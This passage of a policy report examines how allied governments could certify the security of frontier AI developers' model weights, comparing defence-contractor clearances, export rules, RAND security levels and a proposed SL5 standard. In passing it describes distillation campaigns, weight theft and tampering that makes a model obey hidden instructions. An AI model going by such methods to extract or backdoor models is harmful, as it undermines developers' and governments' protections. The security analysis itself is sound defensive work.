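| 2016 | Logistics agreement and the status of "major defence partner" | Use of each other's bases for supplies, and easier access to American technology |
| 2018 | Communications agreement | Supply of American encrypted communications equipment |
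| 2019 | Industrial security annex | Classified work with private Indian companies |
| 2020 | Geospatial agreement | Exchange of maps and satellite data, which can help to guide weapons |

This series took 18 years to complete, partly because Indian governments worried about their independence and about American access to their communications. Each agreement gave officials on both sides some experience working together before they negotiated the next.

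India also ordered the S-400, in 2018, and began receiving it in 2021. The United States sanctioned Turkey's arms procurement agency over its purchase but did not sanction India. One difference is that India had no F-35s for the Russian radar to observe. But in February 2025, when India was already operating the S-400, President Trump spoke of eventually supplying India with the F-35. Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China, which probably explains more of the difference in treatment than any comparison of Indian and Turkish security.

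### Grading states for AI

In January 2025 the United States tried to grade almost every country for access to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced controls on advanced AI chips and on the weights of some closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights. The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses. Its rule became known as the AI diffusion rule.

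The AI diffusion rule began with a worldwide licence requirement, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains. Exceptions then created three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 allies in the top tier and about 120 countries in the middle.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
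|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18, including Australia, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea | No national cap | Generally no licence for companies based in these countries |
| Middle | About 120, including India, Israel and Poland | National cap, with larger amounts for approved operators | Licence, or storage by an approved operator under security conditions |
| Bottom | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes | Effectively barred | Effectively barred |

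The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few if any models had clearly passed at the time. Earlier American rules had controlled the chips used to train models but had not singled out the trained models.

A middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, and could double that limit by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security. Companies based in the United States or a top-tier country could also seek approval to build data centres across the middle tier. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and the top-tier countries, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

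Approved operators had to meet conditions on physical security, staff and suppliers, as well as cyber security at FedRAMP's "High" level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced compute resources* gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but a year for three paragraphs of the conditions. These security conditions were the part of the scheme closest to a facility security clearance. However, the Commerce Department would have decided for itself whether a data centre in Warsaw was secure enough, whereas the Pentagon would rely on the Polish authority's assurance for a missile factory there.

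The tiers did not match NATO membership. Of the United States' 31 NATO allies, 12 were in the top tier and 19 in the middle, including Estonia, Poland and Portugal. The top tier also included Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, with which the United States has no defence treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a cap on its imports would have made little sense.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, so no one saw how it worked in practice. The Bureau told its enforcement officials not to apply it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier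 status.

The US government then began making deals with particular buyers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia had been in the top tier. In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider sales of some less advanced AI chips to China case by case, replacing its earlier presumption of denial. The government did not enforce the control on weights or the rest of the rule, but in 2026 it found other ways to restrict foreign access to models.

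### Security, interests or habit?

The United States has sometimes changed how far it trusts an ally based on an assessment of that ally's security. In April 1999, after unauthorised exports of American weapons technology to and through Canada, the State Department removed several items from Canada's exemption. Canada tightened its controls, and in 2001 the department significantly widened the exemption again, according to the Congressional Research Service. The AUKUS certification likewise depended on the allies' export laws. The 1992 directive also required officials to consider whether to change the disclosure policy after each compromise of American secrets abroad. But Australia's access kept growing after the F-35 theft, and Estonia stayed in NATO's system after the Simm case. And in the Canadian and AUKUS cases, officials were judging laws and export controls, which are easier to examine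 than how well a country protects secrets.

A country's standing can change much faster when American interests change. GAO reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, American officials completed some reviews for Ukraine within hours, and others that would normally have taken a year within weeks. Ukraine had no established arms trade with the United States at the time. Its security system can hardly have improved that quickly, but the American interest in arming it had grown enormously. The different treatment of India and Turkey and the chip sales to the Gulf also fit this explanation.

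Many routine approvals are a matter of habit. One official estimated to GAO that over 70 per cent of cases continue existing sales, for example by supplying spares or updates for equipment the buyer already has, and officials approve them on that basis. This is partly sensible, since somebody reviewed the original sale and an air force can't fly without spares. But an old judgement about a country can stand for decades without anyone reconsidering it. More strikingly, the core exchange of signals intelligence with New Zealand continued after the United States suspended its treaty obligation to defend the country in 1986 and cut back military intelligence, following New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships. New Zealand is still one of the Five Eyes.

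Security therefore seems to work mainly as an entry requirement. Exceeding it does not necessarily get a state more, though failing it may mean receiving less. Allies have little habit to rely on in AI, so interests have even more influence. The diffusion rule let Poland double its supply of chips through an agreement with Washington, but does not appear to have offered it any security test it could pass to join the top tier.

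## How does an AI developer differ from a cleared defence contractor?

A company that makes F-35 parts lets government inspectors in because it agreed to in exchange for classified work. Frontier AI developers have made no such agreement covering their most valuable asset, their model weights. They train their models mainly with private money, own the weights and run the models for paying customers around the world. If Norway asked the US government to vouch for an American developer, US officials would have little legal power to inspect it.

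### Whose secret is it?

A contractor holds a classified drawing on the government's terms, but model weights would be hard to bring under the same rules. Under Executive Order 13526, the main American order on classification, officials may classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Weights that a company trained for its own business normally meet none of these conditions. The main exception is information about nuclear weapon design, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no government contract. Congress could pass a similar law for model weights but has not.

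An AI developer also owns its model weights and can generally publish them, as OpenAI did with two smaller models in August 2025, whereas a contractor that published a SECRET drawing would be committing a crime. In effect, the developer holds originator control. A government could truthfully certify that a model was well guarded, and the developer could lawfully publish it a week later.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) proposed closing this gap for the most dangerous models. A new classification system would treat these models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff would need clearances, and the government would audit the data centres. Less dangerous models would face lighter rules or none. Arnold argues that developers are already targets for foreign intelligence services and that commercial companies cannot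 defend themselves against a determined state.

This would give inspectors the legal basis they lack, but it would have serious drawbacks. Many of the developers' researchers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get American clearances. A developer would probably also need official permission for every data centre abroad that ran the model. Arnold expects political resistance and suggests that the government share the cost of security.

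### Weights abroad and weights at home

A state might want assurances about an AI developer's security in two situations. In the hosting case, a developer's weights run in an ally's data centre, as when Amazon runs Anthropic's models for its cloud customers in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Sydney. In the home case, a state worries about weights that a developer keeps in its home country. The table compares both cases with the F-35, using Norway as the ally.

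| | F-35 drawings in England | American weights in Norway (hosting case) | American weights in the United States (home case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the secret? | US government | American developer | American developer |
| Who wants an assurance? | US government | The developer and the US government | Norwegian government |
| Who has jurisdiction over the site? | British government | Norwegian government | US government |
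| What can the worried party withhold? | Further drawings | New models, and perhaps chips | No secrets |

In the hosting case, the Norwegian authority could clear the data centre, vet the technicians and report break-ins, much as it does for a firm that machines missile parts. If the developer lost confidence in the host, it could stop sending new models. The US government could also refuse export licences for advanced chips, and it has already attached security conditions to chip sales to the Gulf.

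However, the two governments would have to add rules for unclassified weights, as the F-35 partners did for controlled unclassified information.

A data centre also needs all of a model's weights to run it, whereas the Samlesbury plant can build a rear fuselage without seeing the radar drawings. Some recent chips can partly make up for this by keeping weights encrypted while they move through the machine, so that local technicians can run a model without being able to read it. But researchers have found ways around such protections, especially for attackers with physical access to the hardware, so the Norwegian vetting would still matter.

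In the home case, Norway has no drawings to hold back and no agreement to invoke. The United States is in a stronger position because it can restrict Norwegian access to American models. Some governments have other leverage. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the European Union can keep a developer out of a large market. But using these powers would also hurt a government's own companies, and it would attract more attention than an official declining to send the next file.

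### A secret in constant use

NATO's inspectors can compare a registry's log with the documents on its shelves because the documents stay in one place, but AI developers load their models' weights onto many machines at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a trillion weights, each taking one byte, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. One copy needs at least 13 chips, so a developer that used 130,000 chips to serve customers could have 10,000 copies in memory. Software adds and removes copies as demand changes, so an annual inventory like the one DCSA collects from contractors with NATO documents would be out of date almost immediately.

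At an AI developer, inspectors would have to examine the systems that control copying of the model weights. They would need to know who can order a new copy, how much data can leave the network before an alarm goes off, and whether one administrator can turn the alarm off. This takes different skills from checking a contractor's safe, and the next software update could change the answers.

Competitors can also extract some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on a better model's answers. The US National Security Agency, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly made millions of requests,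 partly through shared premium subscriptions and proxy services known as "transfer stations", which get around geographic restrictions. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew. In October a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a bill to develop federal guidance against such campaigns, according to Johnson's *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

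Facility security clearances were not designed to prevent distillation, in which outsiders train an imitation of a model on its outputs, because a weapons plant does not answer questions from the public. Thieves still have reason to steal the weights, which would give them the original model rather than an imitation. But a government that vouched only for a developer's locks, staff and networks would miss an important way for the developer's technology to leak.

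Developers also produce new secrets with their models. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. A private company's files can therefore be as sensitive as a defence contractor's even if no official has classified them.

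### A cleared corner of the company

AI developers do some classified work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When a model processes secret data, a copy runs in an enclave, a computing environment closed off from the developer's ordinary network. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which have long held clearances, operate some of these enclaves. The developer needs cleared engineers to support the model there.

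These contracts protect the government's data and the copy of the model in the enclave. They do not normally bring the developer's main training systems under the same rules, because those systems hold no classified information. A clearance is therefore weak evidence about the security of the weights. A thief who found the enclave too difficult could look for the same model, or a closely related one, on the commercial servers. A developer's office could also be one of the many cleared sites that hold no classified material. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, an experienced defence contractor, but that does not show how well xAI guards its models.

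Congress has tried to use contracts to improve developers' security. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, it told the Pentagon to write physical and cyber security rules for AI contractors and build them into existing schemes such as CMMC. Such rules can apply to a developer only while it wants Pentagon contracts. Unlike many missile-parts firms, the largest developers could lose those contracts and still have billions of dollars in commercial sales.

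The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows another weakness of relying on contracts. During negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Unlike a contractor that has to return its drawings, Anthropic kept its weights, and a dispute over how its models could be used weakened any influence the Pentagon had through contracts over the security of those weights.

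### Help for willing companies

President Trump offered developers help with security in June 2026. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the US National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The help could include:

- intelligence about threats, and joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses
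- assistance with vetting staff
- joint research on security that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

This would give developers some of the benefits of being a defence contractor without the duties. The section sets no minimum standard, gives officials no right to inspect and imposes no penalty on a company that declines. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), also stresses that the partnerships are voluntary. Another section requires baseline security practices, but only for the government's own national security work. The public text mentions allies only in connection with threats from foreign AI, although a classified annex could go further.

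The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. The government does not appear to have announced which companies joined or what help they received. It may have had good reason to stay silent, since a list of partners and their weaknesses would interest spies. The joint warning about Chinese distillation came out in September, but the agencies may have been planning it anyway.

Officials have been more active in reviewing what new models can do. Under an executive order of 2 June, the US National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers can voluntarily submit them for review before release. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The reviews may not be fully voluntary in practice. According to VandeHei, the administration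 has rejected or pulled back several models, and the process resembles "a secret regulatory regime".

An ally could hardly rely on that regime for assurance against the theft of model weights, because the ally would not know what officials had checked or what they could compel a company to fix. A model can also pass a test for dangerous abilities while its weights are stored on a badly protected server.

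On 29 September, Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a separate two-page accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor and a board committee that oversees the system. The controls cover risks such as cyber attacks, biological threats and models that break into other systems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal requirements. The White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

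Congress has also called for an "AI Security Playbook" in a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act, on subjects such as protecting weights, stopping disloyal insiders and deciding on clearances, according to ClearanceJobs. These are close to the subjects an industrial security inspector covers, but a playbook would not by itself bind private developers.

### State and European duties

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow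 the published framework.

California's law does not set a level of protection, so a developer can comply with a modest plan if it describes the plan honestly and carries it out. The developer must report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so it would probably not have to report a spy who quietly copied a model. AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Foreign governments can at least read the published frameworks. But California cannot make treaties with countries such as Norway, so a federal body would have to give any assurance between governments.

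The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice asks developers to state which kinds of attackers their security is meant to stop.

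The EU's requirement for "adequate" protection is the closest existing arrangement to the home case, because it gives a foreign authority legal power over how American developers protect their weights. That power reaches only companies that want to sell in the European market. "Adequate" is also no more precise than the "substantially the same" protection that governments promise each other for classified information. The Commission can demand documents, but it would need American cooperation to inspect a server room in Texas.

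### A regulator in the Commerce Department

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give the US government much stronger powers over developers. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

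| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |

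The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the industrial security system, because federal employees would work inside the companies and test models before any use, including internal use. If these officials also had to check how the companies protected model weights, the Commerce Department could become something like a designated security authority for AI. It would then have first-hand knowledge to share with an ally. The other two bills would leave testing to outside organisations, so the regulator would need to check their work before it could vouch for the results.

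The powers Hashim and colleagues describe address dangerous models more than model theft. A regulator that can block a risky release does not necessarily have the right to inspect staff records or network logs, so Congress would probably have to add explicit rules on theft.

None of the bills has become law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Most of that act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Developers are also lobbying for their own versions. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

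### Investors from the Gulf and elsewhere

Training frontier models is so expensive that American developers have raised billions of dollars abroad, much of it from funds that foreign governments own.

| Developer | Some of its foreign investors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan), MGX (United Arab Emirates) |
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore), Qatar Investment Authority, MGX |
| xAI, before it joined SpaceX | Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Kingdom Holding (Saudi Arabia) |

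The American test for foreign ownership, control or influence would treat SoftBank and MGX differently. SoftBank held about 11 per cent of OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it is a private company from an allied country that has a security agreement with the United States. MGX has a smaller stake but raises more questions. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and also chairs G42, which received American permission to buy advanced chips. G42 is building a large data centre for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, so the same official oversees both an investor in OpenAI and the company that would host its models.

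None of the Gulf funds is publicly known to have a board seat at OpenAI or Anthropic. If none does, the usual remedy would be the mildest one, a board resolution, which the company could easily reword to cover model weights as well as classified information.

Influence through money is harder to exclude. A developer that expects to need another $20 billion next year has a reason to keep its existing investors happy, whether or not they can vote. In a 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf funds some soft power over the company. The American questionnaire on foreign ties has also long included a question on whether a company gets 30 per cent or more of its revenue from foreign sources. A developer with customers worldwide could easily exceed that share without being under anyone's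 control, so officials would need to look at individual customers and partners.

For now, officials apply this test mainly to companies that want a facility clearance, and developers can keep their weights outside it. The Pentagon's wider ownership rule for contracts above $5 million generally exempts commercial services, which may include much of what developers sell. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review investments that give the investor control, a board seat or access to sensitive technical information, but it usually cannot review a small passive stake.

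An ally might judge these investors more strictly than the US government does. It has promoted Gulf investment and approved the accompanying chip sales, so it would be vouching for companies whose foreign ties it helped create.

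## What could one government certify to another about an AI developer?

Britain and the United States can certify factories to each other because they share a scale of classification levels. A site cleared to SECRET may hold SECRET drawings. Model weights carry no such markings, but the American research organisation RAND has proposed a scale of security levels for them, and a government could base a certificate on it. It would be harder to find an official with the right to check whether a developer meets a given level.

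### Five levels of attacker

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from governments and AI developers, and ranked defences by the attackers they should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
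| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | NIST SP 800-171, and access to weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | FedRAMP High, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, and protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

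Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The 110 requirements that the Pentagon sets for contractors holding sensitive unclassified files make up only one item on the list for SL3.

RAND describes its lists as benchmarks for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also warned that thieves can still take an otherwise secure developer's weights if a less secure copy exists, so a certificate would have to account for every copy.

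### A standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5 into something a developer could build. The group states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at AI developers falls short of SL5, and it thinks developers will probably automate AI research before they reach that level.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its acknowledgements include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft adds requirements to ten families of controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security measures. The families cover access, software configuration, identification, buildings, programme management, personnel, purchasing, supply chains, communications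 and system integrity.

The draft includes only measures that a developer must plan years ahead. A shielded building takes years to construct, and a chipmaker must add security features before it finalises a chip's design. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

The design centres on the weight enclave, a group of machines in a single building that holds the most valuable models. The surrounding network has no connection to the internet. Only approved and cryptographically signed code runs in the enclave, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte. If the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, a thief with full control of the machines inside would need about 116 days to send out the whole model. At ten times that speed, the theft would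 take less than 12 days. The method works only if the model's useful output is much smaller than the model, but it is well suited to certification because an inspector can measure the limit.

A model in such an enclave cannot serve the public over the internet, so under the current draft no government could certify an ordinary commercial service at SL5, no matter how well its owner protected it.

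### What secrecy would cost safety research

The enclave would also slow down safety research. Researchers who examine a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights, and the draft would make them test and sign all their code before running it there. They could not try something, look at the result and change a line. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Outside researchers would presumably be among the first to lose access in such a cut.

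The problem grows if a developer also has to protect its methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of security for the techniques behind AI progress, which can leak in a conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. The lower levels are mostly good corporate practice, but the top two could involve isolated rooms and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Safety researchers could hardly compare findings with rival developers under those rules.

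A certificate could cover the weights alone, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for a high security level for its weights and a lower one for its methods. This would let researchers keep publishing, but it would leave a large gap. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival that stole the methods could train a similar model without accessing the certified servers. Covering only the weights is probably still right for a first certificate, because officials can inspect servers much more easily than conversations.

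### What developers claim today

Developers describe their security in ways that are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists alignment with ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines whether controls worked over a period of time. It also lists encryption and a requirement that more than one person approve access to weights. These checks are useful, but these auditors don't attack a company as a foreign intelligence service would.

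Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale. According to a 2025 essay from the American think tank IFP, it planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Anthropic uses its own scale, and announced in May 2025 that it had adopted a standard meant to stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated. In its later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its processes, including security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but judged that the same level of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

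A foreign government can't tell from these statements which developer is the most secure. It would need someone other than the developers to rate them all on the same scale.

### A clearance and the SL5 draft compared

Neither a facility clearance nor the SL5 draft covers everything a foreign government would want to know.

| Subject | Facility clearance | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | A government authority checks and inspects them | Buildings follow American rules for rooms holding the most secret intelligence, but the company approves its own |
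| People | The government vets them using its own records | The company vets them in five tiers, using records it can lawfully obtain |
| Ownership | The authority examines foreign ties and imposes remedies | Only suppliers' ownership comes up |
| Networks | The authority approves systems that hold classified data | Isolated from the internet, with a limit on data leaving the enclave |
| Hardware supply | Not among the main tests for a clearance | Suppliers' records, inspections for tampering, and tests of sample chips |
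| Weights in use | No equivalent | Signed code, and encryption of data passing between chips |

The clearance is weakest in assessing the technology. An inspector could approve a developer's physical security, managers and shareholders without checking whether a technician can read the model weights from a chip's memory.

The SL5 draft has the opposite weakness. It lets the company's chief security officer or site manager decide whether a building meets the rules, and the task force lists as an open question whether such self-approval gives meaningful assurance. The draft's vetting is thorough by commercial standards. Every employee fills in a form modelled on the US government's, and only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, always in pairs. But the company cannot search intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need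 the government's help. They also leave open how to screen citizens of other countries to an equivalent standard, which the operator of a British data centre would need to know. A joint scheme could take its technical requirements from the draft and rely on governments to inspect sites, vet staff and check ownership.

Both systems are mainly about keeping secrets, although the SL5 draft also deals with sabotage. A spy might prefer to alter the weights rather than steal them, so that the model obeys hidden instructions. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a separate set of voluntary standards against such tampering, with upper levels that correspond to SL4 and SL5. A government that relied on a foreign model for its own work would care about tampering at least as much as theft.

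### A draft certificate

The table shows what a certificate might contain. The developer and the figures are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Developer | Example AI, with every subsidiary that holds its weights |
| Sites and clusters covered | Two data centres in California and one in Texas |
| Copies not covered | Commercial servers in four other countries |
| Level | SL3 measures in place; SL4 measures about half complete |
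| Last test | October 2026: six weeks of attacks by a government team, some using an employee's login |
| Result | The team did not obtain the weights; it found two serious faults, since corrected |
| People | 45 can copy weights; the government has vetted 30 and the company 15 |
| Ownership remedies | A foreign state fund owns 4 per cent; a board resolution bars it from weights and security plans |
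| Changes to report | New sites, owners or security chief, and major network changes, within ten days |
| Suspected theft | First notice within 72 hours, then a full report within 30 days |
| Expiry | One year after the test |

NATO's one-page form for factories contains much less detail than this. The extra detail matters because Britain would not have long experience with American inspections of AI developers.

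The 72-hour deadline matches the one the Pentagon already sets for its contractors to report cyber incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers allows five days to report a theft of model weights. A thief can start running a stolen model at once, so even three days is a long time, and the deadline should run from when the developer first suspects a theft.

The duty to report should also cover more than stolen weights. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these models was Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without its filters against biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it,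 and nobody took the weights. A certificate that mentioned only theft would have given an ally no right to be told about the incident.

The certificate covers sites and clusters because models change too quickly for officials to approve each one. American personnel clearances have taken more than six months on average, and a developer may release several models in that time. It also trains many that it never releases, which Anthropic described as standard practice in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Under a site certificate, a new model is covered as soon as the developer moves it to a certified cluster, much as a new drawing is covered when it enters a cleared factory.

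This solves only the administrative part of the problem. A much more capable model will attract stronger attackers, so the security level that was adequate for its predecessor may no longer be enough. The developer can train the new model in months but may need years to build an SL5 site. Britain would have to decide whether SL3 is good enough for what the model can do, and could well conclude from an honest certificate that it is not.

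### How much can a test prove?

The most serious objection to certifying the higher levels is that nobody has tested the standard against the attackers it is meant to stop. A company can hire people to imitate criminals, but not 1,000 experts with a billion dollars and secret knowledge of flaws in its equipment.

A state agency could come closer. IFP proposes that the US National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using break-ins, deception and undisclosed software flaws as well as ordinary hacking. But the agencies might hold back their best methods, because using an undisclosed flaw on an American company risks revealing it.

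Failed test attacks are also limited evidence of security. If each attempt had a 26 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time. So after ten failures, testers can't confidently rule out a one-in-four chance that the next attempt would work, based on the test alone. A stronger attacker would have a better chance than the testers did.

Governments could deal with this by certifying separately which security measures a developer has in place, up to SL5, and the strongest kind of attack the site has withstood in a test. A site might have most of the SL5 measures but have been tested only against an attacker like a criminal syndicate. The receiving government would then know which claims about the site's security were based on test evidence and which were based on judgement.

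### Who could sign?

Several agencies could do part of the work of a designated security authority for AI developers. None has all the necessary powers.

| Body | What it can do now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US: DCSA | Clear and inspect companies with classified contracts | Authority over unclassified weights |
| US: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test models by agreement and help write standards | Power to inspect or penalise |
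| US: US National Security Agency | Imitate state attackers and review models that companies submit | Power to enter a private network without consent |
| US: Bureau of Industry and Security | Require export licences and attach conditions | General authority over how companies store weights at home |
| UK: Ministry of Defence | Clear and inspect sites with classified defence work | Authority over commercial data centres |
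| UK: AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement | Statutory powers, and a tradition of inspecting sites |
| UK: National Cyber Security Centre | Advise companies and help with serious attacks | Power to order a company to change its security |

In the United States, DCSA would be the natural choice to run the scheme, because it already has inspectors, procedures for foreign ownership and contacts abroad. But it struggles to review the sites it already oversees, and would need specialists from the other agencies. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, could maintain the technical requirements. These would be voluntary, like the security controls NIST is now drafting for AI systems, unless Congress decided otherwise.

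In Britain, the Ministry of Defence has experience vouching for companies, while the National Cyber Security Centre knows more about networks. A law could name the ministry as the authority and require it to take the Centre's technical advice. The AI Security Institute would be a less obvious choice because assessing whether a model can help build a weapon does little to prepare it to inspect the building where the model is housed.

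### American weights in a British data centre

Suppose an American developer wants to run its newest model for British customers in a British company's data centre in Slough. The developer and the US government both want to know that the weights will be safe there.

| Step | Legal basis today | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Washington decides whether the weights may leave | American export rules | Exists |
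| 2. Washington asks London to vouch for the data centre | The 1961 security agreement and its 1984 annex cover only classified information | New |
| 3. British officials inspect the building and network | The company can consent; no law sets a standard for protecting weights | New, unless it consents |
| 4. British officials vet the technicians | Government vetting is mainly for people who work with government secrets or at sensitive sites | New for most staff |
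| 5. British officials check the owners | The National Security and Investment Act 2021, mainly when control changes | Partly exists |
| 6. London sends the certificate, and the developer sends encrypted weights | Ordinary correspondence and a commercial contract | Exists |
| 7. The data centre reports a suspected theft to London, which tells Washington | Some cloud providers must report serious disruption; nothing obliges London to pass it on | New |
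| 8. British police investigate, and prosecutors charge the thief | Laws on computer misuse and on stealing trade secrets for a foreign power | Exists |

The US government showed its power at the first step in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any destination in the world, including Britain. According to Just Security, Anthropic suspended both models globally because it could not sort its users by nationality, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of talks. A future order could exempt data centres certified by an allied government. That would give developers a strong reason to use those data centres, and officials an alternative to cutting off everyone's access.

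Steps 2 and 7 need an agreement between the governments. It could be a short annex that explicitly applies the familiar promises to model weights without classifying the weights.

A contract could at first accomplish much of steps 3 and 4. The developer could refuse to send its weights unless the data centre accepted British inspectors and let them vet a small group of technicians, provided ministers allowed vetting for this purpose. The inspectors should concentrate on physical access to the machines, because a technician alone with one for an hour could be more dangerous than a hacker. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, and that commercial designs do not claim to resist physical attacks.

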